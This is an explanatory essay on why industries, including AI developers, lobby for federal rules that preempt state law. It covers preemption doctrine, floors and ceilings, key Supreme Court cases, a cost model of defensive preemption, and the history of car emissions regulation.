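# Why AI Developers Lobby for National Rules, and What the History of Preemption Predicts

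## What preemption is and the forms it takes

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. In the United States the word usually refers to federal law overriding state law, and preemptive federal statutes govern large parts of the economy, including drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and tobacco. Companies that oppose a state rule often ask Congress to regulate the same thing, partly because the federal rule they want would block the state ones. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of how Congress handled earlier technologies, found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one.

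Artificial intelligence is the newest case. Riggs's *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay written at Yale Law School, lists some of the state laws at issue: Illinois bans the use of AI in therapy, several states have outlawed deceptive deepfakes, and California requires large developers to disclose their safety policies. Supporters of a single national rule call the result a patchwork, the industry's usual word for differing state laws on one product, and argue that it slows innovation and favors large incumbents over startups. President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Opponents reply that AI is changing so quickly that experiments in different states are worth more than uniformity, and that states already govern many of the fields where people use AI, from policing to education. They also object that some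 federal proposals, including a ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, would have removed state rules without replacing them.

### The Supremacy Clause and three kinds of preemption

The legal basis for preemption is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with a law that Congress validly passed under another of its powers, such as its power over interstate commerce, judges must apply the federal law. The clause itself gives Congress no new power. A president cannot displace state law merely by preferring a different policy. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, state law ordinarily gives way either when Congress passes a statute that preempts it or when a court finds that it conflicts with valid federal law. The AI Litigation Task Force that the Justice Department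 set up in January 2026 can therefore sue states over their AI laws, but it cannot cancel those laws itself.

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, give examples of each.

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes a provision into a statute that explicitly overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

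Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left the states no room at all. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state may not add its own safety rules for reactors even if they would complement the federal ones. (The edges of a field can be surprising. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants, because the state's stated worry was economic.)

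Conflict preemption occurs when a firm cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. The Court's example of the first kind is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on those with less than 8%, which would leave a grower with nothing to sell.

How much state law an express preemption clause displaces depends heavily on a few words. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject is very broad. It is narrower if it displaces them only once federal rules are "covering" the subject. Under the railroad safety statute, which uses that narrower wording, federal speed limits ended state lawsuits over a train's speed, but federal rules on grade crossings did not end lawsuits over missing warning devices. A third common formula bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal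 ones. It defeats a stricter state rule even where a company could easily comply with both, though the Court has twice read it to allow state requirements that match the federal ones.

The Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". A state defending a safety law cannot count on this presumption. Adkins and colleagues show that the justices have applied it inconsistently, and that a 2016 decision suggested it does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

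### Floors, ceilings and the arrangements between them

Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. A federal floor sets a minimum level of protection that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling sets a level they may not exceed. A national cap on pollution is therefore a floor if states may set a lower cap. A savings clause lists the state laws or lawsuits that a federal statute leaves in force. A waiver is federal permission for a state to keep a stricter rule than the national one, and the best-known example is California's for car emissions. A moratorium bans state regulation for a set period without putting a federal rule in its place.

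Suppose that Congress limits factories to 10 units of some pollutant a day, and that one state would prefer a limit of 5.

| Federal arrangement | May the state impose its limit of 5? | What a factory there must do |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10 | Yes | Stay under 5 |
| Ceiling of 10 | No | Stay under 10 |
| Ceiling of 10, with a savings clause for lawsuits | No, but neighbors who fall ill may still sue a factory that releases 8 | Stay under 10, and take whatever further care a jury might expect |
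| Ceiling of 10, with a waiver for this state | Yes, though other states may not | Stay under 5 here and under 10 elsewhere |
| Ten-year moratorium, with no federal limit | Not for ten years | Nothing, as far as this pollutant goes |

A looser state limit, say 15, would have no effect under the first four arrangements, because the factory would still have to meet the federal limit of 10. For this reason, Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, hold that floors need no justification beyond the supremacy of federal law. A ceiling needs a separate justification, because a factory that keeps to 5 units also keeps to 10, so the stricter state rule seems to serve the federal goal.

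A federal floor guards against too much risk, and a ceiling guards against too much regulation. In the best-known account of the difference, *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the legal scholar William Buzbee argues that they are also different kinds of institution. If a floor turns out to be too lax, a state can tighten it, and lawsuits can bring out evidence that the federal agency never saw. A ceiling leaves the decision with one body at one time, which is why Buzbee prefers the label "unitary federal choice". If that body gets it wrong, nobody else can correct it. Agencies and legislatures can be expected to make mistakes because they are slow to revisit old decisions, their information goes out of date, and they are open to regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

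Defenders of ceilings answer that they want a single final decision because manufacturers can plan around it. Buzbee acknowledges this argument. The benefit is real, and it is greater where the right answer is unlikely to change soon.

Buzbee also described ceilings as rare before about 2006. That may understate how long Congress has been enacting them, since older laws on pesticide labels, meat inspection and medical devices bar state requirements that are additional to or different from the federal ones.

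Savings clauses can protect less than they seem to. The federal car safety statute has one, which says that meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability at common law (rules made by judges case by case). In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt a lawsuit over a car with no driver's airbag. But the Court still threw out the lawsuit, because the Transportation Department had wanted carmakers to introduce a mix of airbags and other restraints gradually, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have been an obstacle to that plan. So whether a federal law blocks lawsuits can also depend on the purposes that a court later finds in the federal rules, not only on what the law says about lawsuits.

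### Whether lawsuits survive

A federal standard may block lawsuits as well as state regulations. This matters because the threat of large damages gives a company a reason to change a dangerous design even if no regulator has told it to, and because lawsuits are how injured people get compensation. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases, decided a year apart, about products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

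*Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) began when a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label warned against using the device in arteries like his, and the doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, but the Supreme Court decided the case under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. That law forbids states to impose any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Eight of the nine justices held that a state's ordinary negligence law imposes "requirements" just as a regulation does, and that Riegel's claims were therefore barred.

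Justice Scalia's opinion also defended the result as policy. Scalia wrote that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design" because the patients whom the device helped are not in court. State law might push a manufacturer toward a catheter that is safer but works less well. This seriously challenges the view that a stricter state rule can only help. That view is more plausible for a pollutant, where less is better, than for a product whose benefits come with risks.

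Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take away the remedy of so many injured patients without saying so, especially as it had created no federal compensation to replace it. Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients better after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, was linked to serious infections and several deaths. Justice Stevens voted with the majority but agreed with much of this history. He thought Congress had been worried about state approval schemes such as California's but had chosen words that covered more than it envisaged.

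The ruling had limits. Patients can still sue under state law if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. And the protection applied to devices that had gone through full premarket approval, an unusually close federal review on which the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. In 2005 only 32 devices received this approval, while 3,148 reached the market because they were found substantially equivalent to an older device. The Court had earlier held that this second process did not block patients' state-law suits.

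Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. A Vermont jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had given too weak a warning, although the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three, with Stevens writing for the majority. Federal law had no express preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for medical devices, so Wyeth had to argue that the lawsuit conflicted with federal law. The majority held that it did not, because Wyeth could have strengthened the label on its own initiative. Congress had known about such lawsuits for 70 years without stopping them, and Stevens took this as strong evidence that it never meant FDA oversight to be the only safeguard (JURIST, *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in drug labeling case*, 2009). Breyer added in a concurrence that lawsuits sometimes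 help the agency "uncover unknown drug hazards".

The main difference between the two cases is one clause in a statute. The results can look arbitrary to the people affected, and later decisions made them look more so. Manufacturers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label and cannot change it on their own, so in 2011 and 2013 the Court held that federal law barred claims that they should have given stronger warnings. As a result, a patient who could sue over the label on a brand-name drug may be unable to sue over the identical label on its generic copy.

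### The limit in *Murphy*, and why a bare moratorium is uncertain

Congress can override state law only in certain ways. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act made it unlawful for states to "authorize" gambling on sports but did not make sports gambling a federal crime. New Jersey repealed parts of its ban, and the sports leagues sued. The Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). Justice Alito wrote for the majority that Congress may regulate individuals but may not give orders to state legislatures, and that ordering them not to pass a law is as bad as ordering them to pass one. Lawyers call this the anticommandeering rule. One reason Alito gave for it is accountability, since voters know whom to blame when Congress regulates people directly.

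A preemption provision therefore has to meet two conditions. It must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and it must be best read as regulating private actors. On Alito's account, express, field and conflict preemption all work the same way. Congress gives private parties a right or a duty, and a state law that conflicts with it yields. A provision can meet the second condition even if it is worded as an order to the states. The airline statute is worded that way, but the Supreme Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to conduct their business subject only to federal constraints. The betting provision failed the second condition because it neither gave private parties a right to take bets nor prohibited them from doing so.

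A federal limit of 10 units on a pollutant plainly regulates factories. A law that only bars states from regulating the pollutant for ten years looks more like an order to legislatures. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* as requiring Congress to pair preemption with a federal scheme that governs private conduct. On that reading, a moratorium on state AI laws without such a scheme would be unconstitutional.

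Riggs disagrees, while thinking that broad preemption with no federal standard would be a bad idea. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an express preemption clause for want of a federal scheme, and Congress can create a right without regulating anything, much as the First Amendment protects speech without an agency to administer it. The harder objection concerns a moratorium that stops only new state laws. If California had already banned students from using AI to write essays, and Montana had not, the ban would stay in force in one state while the other could no longer adopt it. It is then difficult to say what federal right Americans share. Riggs's answer is that everyone would gain a right not to be subject to state AI laws passed after a certain date. (The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have avoided this particular problem, since it covered the enforcement of existing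 laws too.)

Riggs probably has the stronger argument about the wording of *Murphy*, which allows for federal laws that confer rights as well as laws that impose restrictions. But the airline statute, the main precedent for reading a command to the states as a private right, left some federal constraints on the airlines, while a bare moratorium would leave AI developers with no federal constraints specific to AI, so the question is still open. Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by placing a federal duty on developers, even a light one, and barring the states from adding to it. Anyone who wants state AI laws overridden therefore has a legal reason, apart from any political one, to ask for a national rule.

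## Why a regulated industry asks for a national rule

The political reason is that a federal rule may cost a company less than the state rules it would otherwise face. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that the car and soft coal industries had helped bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws, including the car emissions laws of 1965 and 1967. State laws were getting stricter and threatened to conflict, and both industries wanted a uniform federal standard that would override the state laws.

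DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, built on this account and used the name "defensive preemption" for industry support of a federal rule because it would block stricter or conflicting state rules. The American Prospect (2017) criticizes this behavior when industries persuade Congress to create a weak federal program in order to displace strong state ones. It does not object to preemption itself, and approves of the way the Voting Rights Act overrides state laws that restrict minority voting.

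### Why state laws send both sides to Congress

DeShazo and Freeman also argued that state action drives reformers to Congress. Earlier scholars had said that reformers ask for federal minimum standards because states might relax their own to attract factories, known as a race to the bottom, or because a state has little reason to stop pollution that drifts into its neighbors. DeShazo and Freeman thought that neither explanation fitted climate change. But state climate programs still left environmentalists dissatisfied, so they wanted a federal law at the same time as industry wanted relief from the states. DeShazo and Freeman called this convergence "the regulatory sweet spot".

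Reformers and industry want different laws, but they can bargain. Reformers can accept preemption if industry accepts a stricter national standard than Congress would have passed on its own.

Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that Congress benefits when state regulation leads businesses to seek a national rule. Its members tend to avoid divisive questions, leaving them to agencies while they attend to constituent services. State regulation disrupts this habit because businesses then demand an answer from Congress. Hills concludes that courts should be slow to find preemption where a statute does not clearly provide for it. Business groups have more consistent reasons to seek preemption than their opponents have to fight it, so Congress is more likely to face the question if business has to ask for it. The debate would also be more public, because the opponents rely more on publicity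 than on congressional procedure.

Demand from both sides does not guarantee a law. DeShazo and Freeman expected federal climate legislation soon, probably with a cap-and-trade scheme (a limit on total emissions, with permits that companies can buy and sell). Congress had still not acted when Johnston (2014) tried to explain why in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*. Johnston looked at the economic interests of whole states. Federal limits on carbon dioxide would have favored the minority of states that rely heavily on hydroelectric and nuclear power over the majority that burn more coal or gas. Voters would also have seen few of the quick local benefits that had made cleaner air and water popular around 1970. Defensive preemption can therefore explain why and when an industry asks Congress for a law, but the industry may not have the votes to pass it.

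### How one state's rule can become the national one

A company that sells in every state often finds it cheaper to make every unit to the strictest state's standard than to make a special version for that state, provided the state is too large a market to abandon. The political scientist David Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, called this the California effect. Californians spent roughly one in every eight US consumer dollars in 2020, according to a radio report on KNAU (2022). After California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars, an article from the Cato Institute predicted that carmakers would alter the cars they sold nationwide, even though Congress had rejected that approach.

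*Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) measures how far a rule in one market changes products in another. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers about $700 to $1,500 toward a new car that beat a fuel economy target for its weight. Only some of the models that Japanese carmakers sold in the United States were also sold in Japan, which made it possible to compare the two groups. The subsidy improved fuel economy by 25.2% in Japan and by 8.65% in the American versions of the affected models, although no American buyer received it. Americans bought more of these cars and drove them further, so about three-quarters of the resulting cut in carbon dioxide came from the United States.

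The effect is real, but in this case only about a third of the improvement carried over to the other market. The share probably varies a lot by product. A charging port leaves little room for compromise, and after the European Union required USB-C ports, Apple put them in new iPhones everywhere. The effect may also be larger between American states than between Japan and the United States, because Ito and colleagues found that the link came mainly from cars built in one place and shipped to both markets.

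The kind of rule also matters, because a car has to meet the standards of the place where it is sold, while a factory only has to obey the laws of the place where it stands. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied total spending on pollution control in each state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. This is evidence that states don't generally follow California, but it is weaker evidence against Vogel's claim about cars, since total spending includes a great deal unrelated to product design.

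### A worked example

Suppose a firm makes one product for the whole country and pays only to meet the strictest rule in force, because a product that meets that rule also meets the weaker ones. State rules now cost the firm $10 million a year, and with probability *p* another state will pass a law that raises the cost to $60 million. Congress is considering a rule that would cost the firm $20 million.

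If Congress does nothing, the firm's expected cost in millions of dollars is 10(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 10 + 50*p*. A federal ceiling costs 20 whatever the states do. A federal floor costs 20 if the new state law fails and 60 if it passes, so its expected cost is 20(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 20 + 40*p*.

| Chance of the new state law | No federal rule | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
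| 0 | $10m | $20m | $20m |
| 0.1 | $15m | $20m | $24m |
| 0.2 | $20m | $20m | $28m |
| 0.5 | $35m | $20m | $40m |
| 1 | $60m | $20m | $60m |

The firm prefers the ceiling to no federal rule when *p* exceeds 0.2. The floor never costs less than no federal rule, and it costs the same only when the new state law is certain. A firm that cares only about compliance costs could therefore campaign for a federal standard and then oppose the same standard if Congress let states exceed it.

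The same arithmetic gives the most expensive national rule the firm would accept in exchange for preemption. If the firm puts the chance of the new law at one in two, it should accept any ceiling that costs less than $35 million, three and a half times what it pays now. Reformers can use a credible threat from the states to get a stricter national rule, but they lose that leverage once the ceiling is in place.

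The firm would prefer a weaker ceiling. A ceiling that cost it less than $10 million would be worth having even if no new state law were coming, and a moratorium with no federal rule would cost it nothing. On these numbers, a firm should ask for a substantial federal rule only if it doubts that Congress would pass a cheaper alternative or that the courts would uphold one.

One of the two assumptions that most affect the result is that the new state law is equally likely with or without a federal floor. State legislators might lose interest once Congress had acted. If a floor cut the chance of the new law from 0.5 to 0.1, the firm's expected cost would be $24 million, compared with $35 million with no federal rule, and the firm would have a selfish reason to support the floor.

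The Japanese evidence only partly supports the other assumption, that a single product must meet the strictest rule. If the firm could sell a separate version only in the strict state, the new law might raise its costs to $25 million instead of $60 million. The firm would then want the ceiling only if *p* were above two-thirds. The assumption can also understate costs. Where each state demands its own reports and definitions, one product cannot satisfy them all, so the costs add up and the firm would want a ceiling at a lower *p*.

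### Motives other than fear of a stricter state

Some firms want regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose a mandatory product standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost per unit and $5 to the cost of making one more unit at a small firm. The small firms cut output, and the market price rises. If it rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra dollar on every unit even if it sells no more than before. If it rises by only 50 cents, the standard leaves the dominant firm worse off. The price rises most where customers cannot easily do without the product.

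Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat than predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out small ones. Raising rivals' costs requires no period of losses and can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market. Fixed compliance costs suit this strategy because they burden small companies more. A rule that costs every company $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 40% from one with $50 million.

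This motive gives a firm no particular reason to want state rules overridden, and it can lead a firm to support a floor. In Johnston's account of the federal Clean Air Act, industry in heavily polluted states backed national minimum standards. Those states were already moving toward regulation, and the federal minimum imposed costs on less developed states competing with them for factories. Something similar may have happened in Europe in the 1970s, when German carmakers asked the European Commission for stricter emissions rules, as KNAU reported. They already had to meet California's standards to sell there, so a strict European rule would have cost them less than it would have cost rivals that sold only at home.

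Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gave the broadest version of the idea, that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its products, or fix prices. Stigler thought that established firms usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

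State regulation can also serve incumbents, as in one of Stigler's examples. In the early 1930s the railroads fought the new trucking industry partly through state weight limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits on trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because average rail hauls were longer.

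Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and noted that politics often gives small firms more influence than the market does. When the government rationed the right to import oil, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received only 3.8%. Later readers still thought his general claim went too far. A ProMarket essay written fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

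According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which rules that protect people on balance can still favor large firms. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the bank safety rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to close or merge. A rule can therefore improve safety even if its supporters backed it for selfish reasons.

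Protection from lawsuits is a separate benefit, and some industries may value it more than relief from state regulators. Suppose the firm in the worked example also expects to pay $15 million a year in damages, which raises its expected cost without a federal rule to 25 + 50*p*. A $20 million ceiling that also barred the lawsuits would be cheaper even if there were no chance of a new state law. If Congress added a savings clause preserving the lawsuits, the firm would again want the ceiling only when *p* exceeded 0.2. The wording of the savings clause can therefore matter to the firm as much as the standard itself.

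A company can have good reason to want uniform rules even if it does not want weak ones. Following fifty sets of definitions, forms and deadlines costs money without making anyone safer, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. Ito and colleagues found that improving a car model for one of two countries lowered the cost of improving it for the other, as one would expect if common designs save money. Adkins and colleagues note that supporters of preemption also point to the expertise a federal agency can build.

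A national rule can also be defended on democratic grounds, because if California's standard determines what Ohioans can buy, Ohioans bear part of the cost of a law made by people they cannot vote out. Johnston points out that a state may regulate too strictly when its own residents get the benefits and outsiders bear the costs. He adds that the opposite problem, states doing too little about pollution that harms their neighbors, has mattered more in practice.

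Uniformity can also be wasteful, as an example from Johnston shows. Three states each have a polluted lake that would cost $100 to clean. The benefit would be $20 in one state, $110 in another and $150 in the last. If each state decides for itself, only the two that gain would clean their lakes. If a national legislature has to choose one policy for all three, the majority votes to clean every lake, and one state spends $100 for a benefit of $20. A single rule makes the most sense when people everywhere need roughly the same protection and differences between state rules are expensive.

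A company's leaders may sincerely want its product to be safer but be unable to act alone, because precautions cost money and customers may go to a cheaper rival. A rule that binds every competitor solves this problem, but a state law may not be enough if some competitors can avoid it. Such a company would normally have no reason to stop states from going further. It might still favor a ceiling if it believed some state rules would do harm, for instance by diverting money from testing to paperwork.

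It is hard to judge a company's sincerity from its arguments, because people can usually find a respectable argument for a rule that favors them. The Mercatus Center observes, for example, that the standard Magna Carta set for cloth matched only the looms of London weavers.

### Five tests

An industry's behavior is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it states. The table lists the most likely result of each motive, with Stigler's barriers to entry counted as a way of burdening rivals.

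| What to observe | Blocking stricter states | Burdening rivals | Avoiding lawsuits | Having one rule | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the request comes | When a strict state law passes or looks likely | When rivals would find the rule harder to meet | When large verdicts look likely | When state rules start to differ | When evidence of danger appears, even if no state has acted |
| Floor or ceiling | Ceiling | Either | Ceiling that also bars lawsuits | Ceiling | Floor, or a strict ceiling |
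| Strictness beside the strictest state | Weaker than the state law the firm fears | Strict, but cheap for the firm | Any level | Any level, including the strictest state's | At least as strict |
| Which firms back it | Most firms that sell in the strict states | Large firms, or those that already comply | Firms with the most exposure to lawsuits | Firms of all sizes that sell in many states | Firms that already spend heavily on safety |
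| How they behave in the states | Oppose strict bills, perhaps back mild ones | Back strict bills they already meet | Oppose bills that let people sue | Back identical bills everywhere | Back strict bills, even costly ones |

The timing of a firm's request for a national rule is the weakest test of its motive. A strict new state law raises the highest standard firms must meet and makes state rules less uniform, so a firm that then asks for a national rule may want to block the law or may want uniformity. A request made before any state has acted better fits a concern for safety or a plan to burden rivals, although the firm may have expected state laws to follow.

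A firm might support a federal ceiling for any of several motives. Support for a floor is better evidence of what a firm wants, because a floor lets states set stricter rules, leaves the rules different from state to state, and does not by itself bar lawsuits. A firm that backs a floor probably wants safety or an advantage over rivals, unless it hopes that a federal law will reduce the pressure on state legislators to act.

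When a firm asks for a ceiling, the strictness of the ceiling it proposes is the best way to tell whether it wants uniformity or wants to block stricter states. A firm that objects only to the differences between state laws should be willing to accept the strictest state's rule for the whole country, while a firm that objects to that rule's strictness will not. The worked example suggests that a firm that wants to block the states, and has to concede something in return, will offer a rule somewhere between the current rules and the one it fears.

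Knowing who supports a national rule mainly helps show whether it is meant to hurt rivals. If small companies back the rule alongside large ones, or if it exempts small companies, it is probably not an attempt to burden them, though it could still be aimed at a mid-sized competitor. If only large companies back it, their motive is harder to determine. The largest firms are often the ones that already spend the most on safety, so a strict rule would help them against their rivals whether or not they intended that.

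A firm's motives are hardest to fake in the states, because a firm that supports a strict state bill may have to comply with it. Support for a mild bill is weaker evidence, since the firm may want other states to copy the bill, which would bring uniformity, or may hope to head off something tougher. Even a firm that supports a strict bill may already comply with it and want its competitors to bear the same cost. The clearest sign that a firm is concerned about safety is its support for a rule that it does not yet meet and that would be at least as hard for it to meet as for its rivals.

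## Car emissions: a threat from several states produces a national standard

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian based much of their account of defensive preemption on the car industry, whose dealings with regulators began with smog. In July 1943, a thick fog burned the eyes and noses of people in Los Angeles, who at first thought it was a Japanese chemical attack. Raether (2020), in *Commandeering, Preemption, and Vehicle Emissions Regulation Post-Murphy v. NCAA*, recounts that scientists took nearly a decade to identify traffic as the cause. Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, published the first study linking cars to smog in 1950, and California adopted the country's first car emissions standards in 1961.

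Carmakers opposed the rules and said they could not control exhaust before the 1967 models. California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two workable devices. In 1964 the state approved four, all from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then found they could meet the limits on the 1966 models with their own designs.

After failing to stop California from regulating emissions, the industry tried to keep the state's rules from spreading. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how carmakers began to argue that California was a special case, so neither Congress nor other states needed to copy it. There was some truth in this, since Los Angeles has strong sunlight and mountains that trap dirty air. Limiting the rules to California was also the cheapest outcome still available to the carmakers, who would have to build a special version for only one state.

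The argument stopped working when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. The industry then called for national standards, and in 1965 Congress gave the executive branch the power to set them. The first federal limits applied to 1968 models and were closely modeled on those California had imposed two years earlier. The carmakers most wanted federal standards to displace state ones, but the 1965 law did not do that.

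The carmakers got most of what they wanted in the Air Quality Act of 1967, after a long fight over California. The state argued that its smog needed special treatment and that air pollution was primarily a matter for the states. A House committee, prompted by John Dingell of Michigan, approved a version that would have let only federal officials set stricter standards for California. California's representatives persuaded the full House to reverse this. The final law overrode state emissions standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. The carmakers had spent years saying that California was unlike anywhere else, which probably weakened their argument that it should follow the same rule as other states.

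The carmakers' behavior fits two motives, a desire for uniform rules and a fear of stricter ones. They accepted roughly the strictest state's existing limits for the whole country, as a firm that only wanted uniformity would. But they also wanted to stop California from going further, which suggests that they feared its future rules more than its current ones. Concern for clean air explains much less of their behavior. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting to it.

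### Two standards instead of one or fifty

The waiver is still in section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which bars states from setting emissions standards for new vehicles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. EPA can refuse a waiver only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards give carmakers too little time to develop the technology.

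Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards. Those states must copy the standards exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. If the federal limit on a pollutant is 10 units and California's is 5, New York may choose 10 or 5, but not 7. A carmaker therefore never has to build more than two versions of a car, however many states want cleaner air. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could tolerate two standards but not more.

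The arrangement gives California considerable influence. According to *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026), the state has received more than 100 waivers, and 16 other states have adopted at least some of its rules. Raether notes that EPA had sometimes delayed a waiver or denied part of one, and had once rejected a waiver outright before reversing itself. By 2018 California's regulators described themselves as co-regulating a third of the national market for cars and light trucks, and a market that large makes the California effect stronger.

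Even with only two standards, a carmaker can face a different compliance problem in each state if a rule limits the average emissions of the cars it sells there. Suppose the limit is an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and a company sells a small car that emits 200 and a large one that emits 300. In a state where buyers choose equal numbers of each, the company's average is 250 and it complies. In a state where three-quarters of buyers choose the large car, its average is 275 and it breaks the rule. Carmakers had this problem in mind when they complained about a patchwork of greenhouse-gas rules. The problem was real, although regulators can reduce it by letting companies average their sales across states.

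### Congress demands cuts of 90 percent

A ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules, but Congress can still tighten the national standard. By 1970 air pollution had become a major national issue, and President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, were competing to look tougher on it. The Clean Air Act of that year required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 models, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by the 1976 models. Congress wrote these reductions into the statute, so carmakers could not negotiate smaller ones with an agency. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production after January 1, 1975.

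The earlier worked example left this risk out. In it, the firm preferred a $20 million federal ceiling once *p*, the chance of a costly new state law, passed 0.2. Suppose there is also a chance *q* that Congress will later tighten the ceiling until it costs $60 million, the same as the new state law. The ceiling's expected cost is then 20 + 40*q* million dollars, and the firm should prefer it only if *p* exceeds 0.2 + 0.8*q*. If *q* is 0.25, the threshold doubles to 0.4.

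By asking for national rules, the carmakers had helped establish that the federal government set emissions standards, and they could no longer argue that the matter belonged to the states. But they did not necessarily bring the 1970 law on themselves, because public anger about pollution might have produced it anyway. In that case, their earlier request did them little harm.

The automakers won delays. EPA postponed the 1975 deadline by a year, and Congress and the agency then granted further extensions. New cars met the hydrocarbon target in 1980 and mostly met the carbon monoxide target in 1981. Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. Iacocca was right that the industry would not meet the original timetable, but it survived the cuts he considered dangerous, which arrived about six years late.

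### What happened to emissions

The table compares a typical car without pollution controls with the legal limits for new cars, in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 10.6 | 84 | 4.1 |
| Federal limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Federal limit, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

By 1981 the federal limits were 96% below uncontrolled levels for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and 76% below for nitrogen oxides. The limits kept falling, and EPA estimates that new cars are now about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for the common pollutants. Cars pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, especially as they age, so the limits overstate the improvement somewhat.

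Air measurements support this. Dow reports that pollutants from vehicles fell by 98% in the Los Angeles basin over half a century. The figure comes from a 2012 study by government scientists and covers only volatile organic compounds, one of the main ingredients of smog. The drop is still remarkable, because people in the region were burning about three times as much fuel at the end of the period as at the beginning.

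It is harder to establish how much of this California achieved by itself, because cars in Los Angeles also had to meet federal rules. California's 1975 limits were 40% lower than the federal ones for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and about 35% lower for nitrogen oxides. The state also usually acted first. Its exhaust limits came two years before the federal ones in the 1960s, and the federal standards of 2014 largely followed rules that California had adopted in 2012. So the waiver probably brought cleaner cars to the whole country sooner, by showing that stricter limits were achievable. But national standards might have become strict without it, since the 1970 federal targets went well beyond anything California then required.

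### Johnston's rival account

Johnston attributes the 1970 Act to the competition for factories described earlier, in which heavily polluted states gained from a federal minimum standard that raised costs in less developed states. On this account, residents of the polluted states had become rich enough to want cleaner air, so Congress was not making up for neglect by those states.

Johnston uses a model of majority voting to show how such a law could pass. Most states would have regulated at least as strictly on their own, so the national minimum changes nothing for them. It raises the standard only in a minority of states, where most voters would have chosen a weaker one. Industry and labor in the polluted states support the minimum, and so do environmentalists in the undeveloped states, who could not have won it in their own states.

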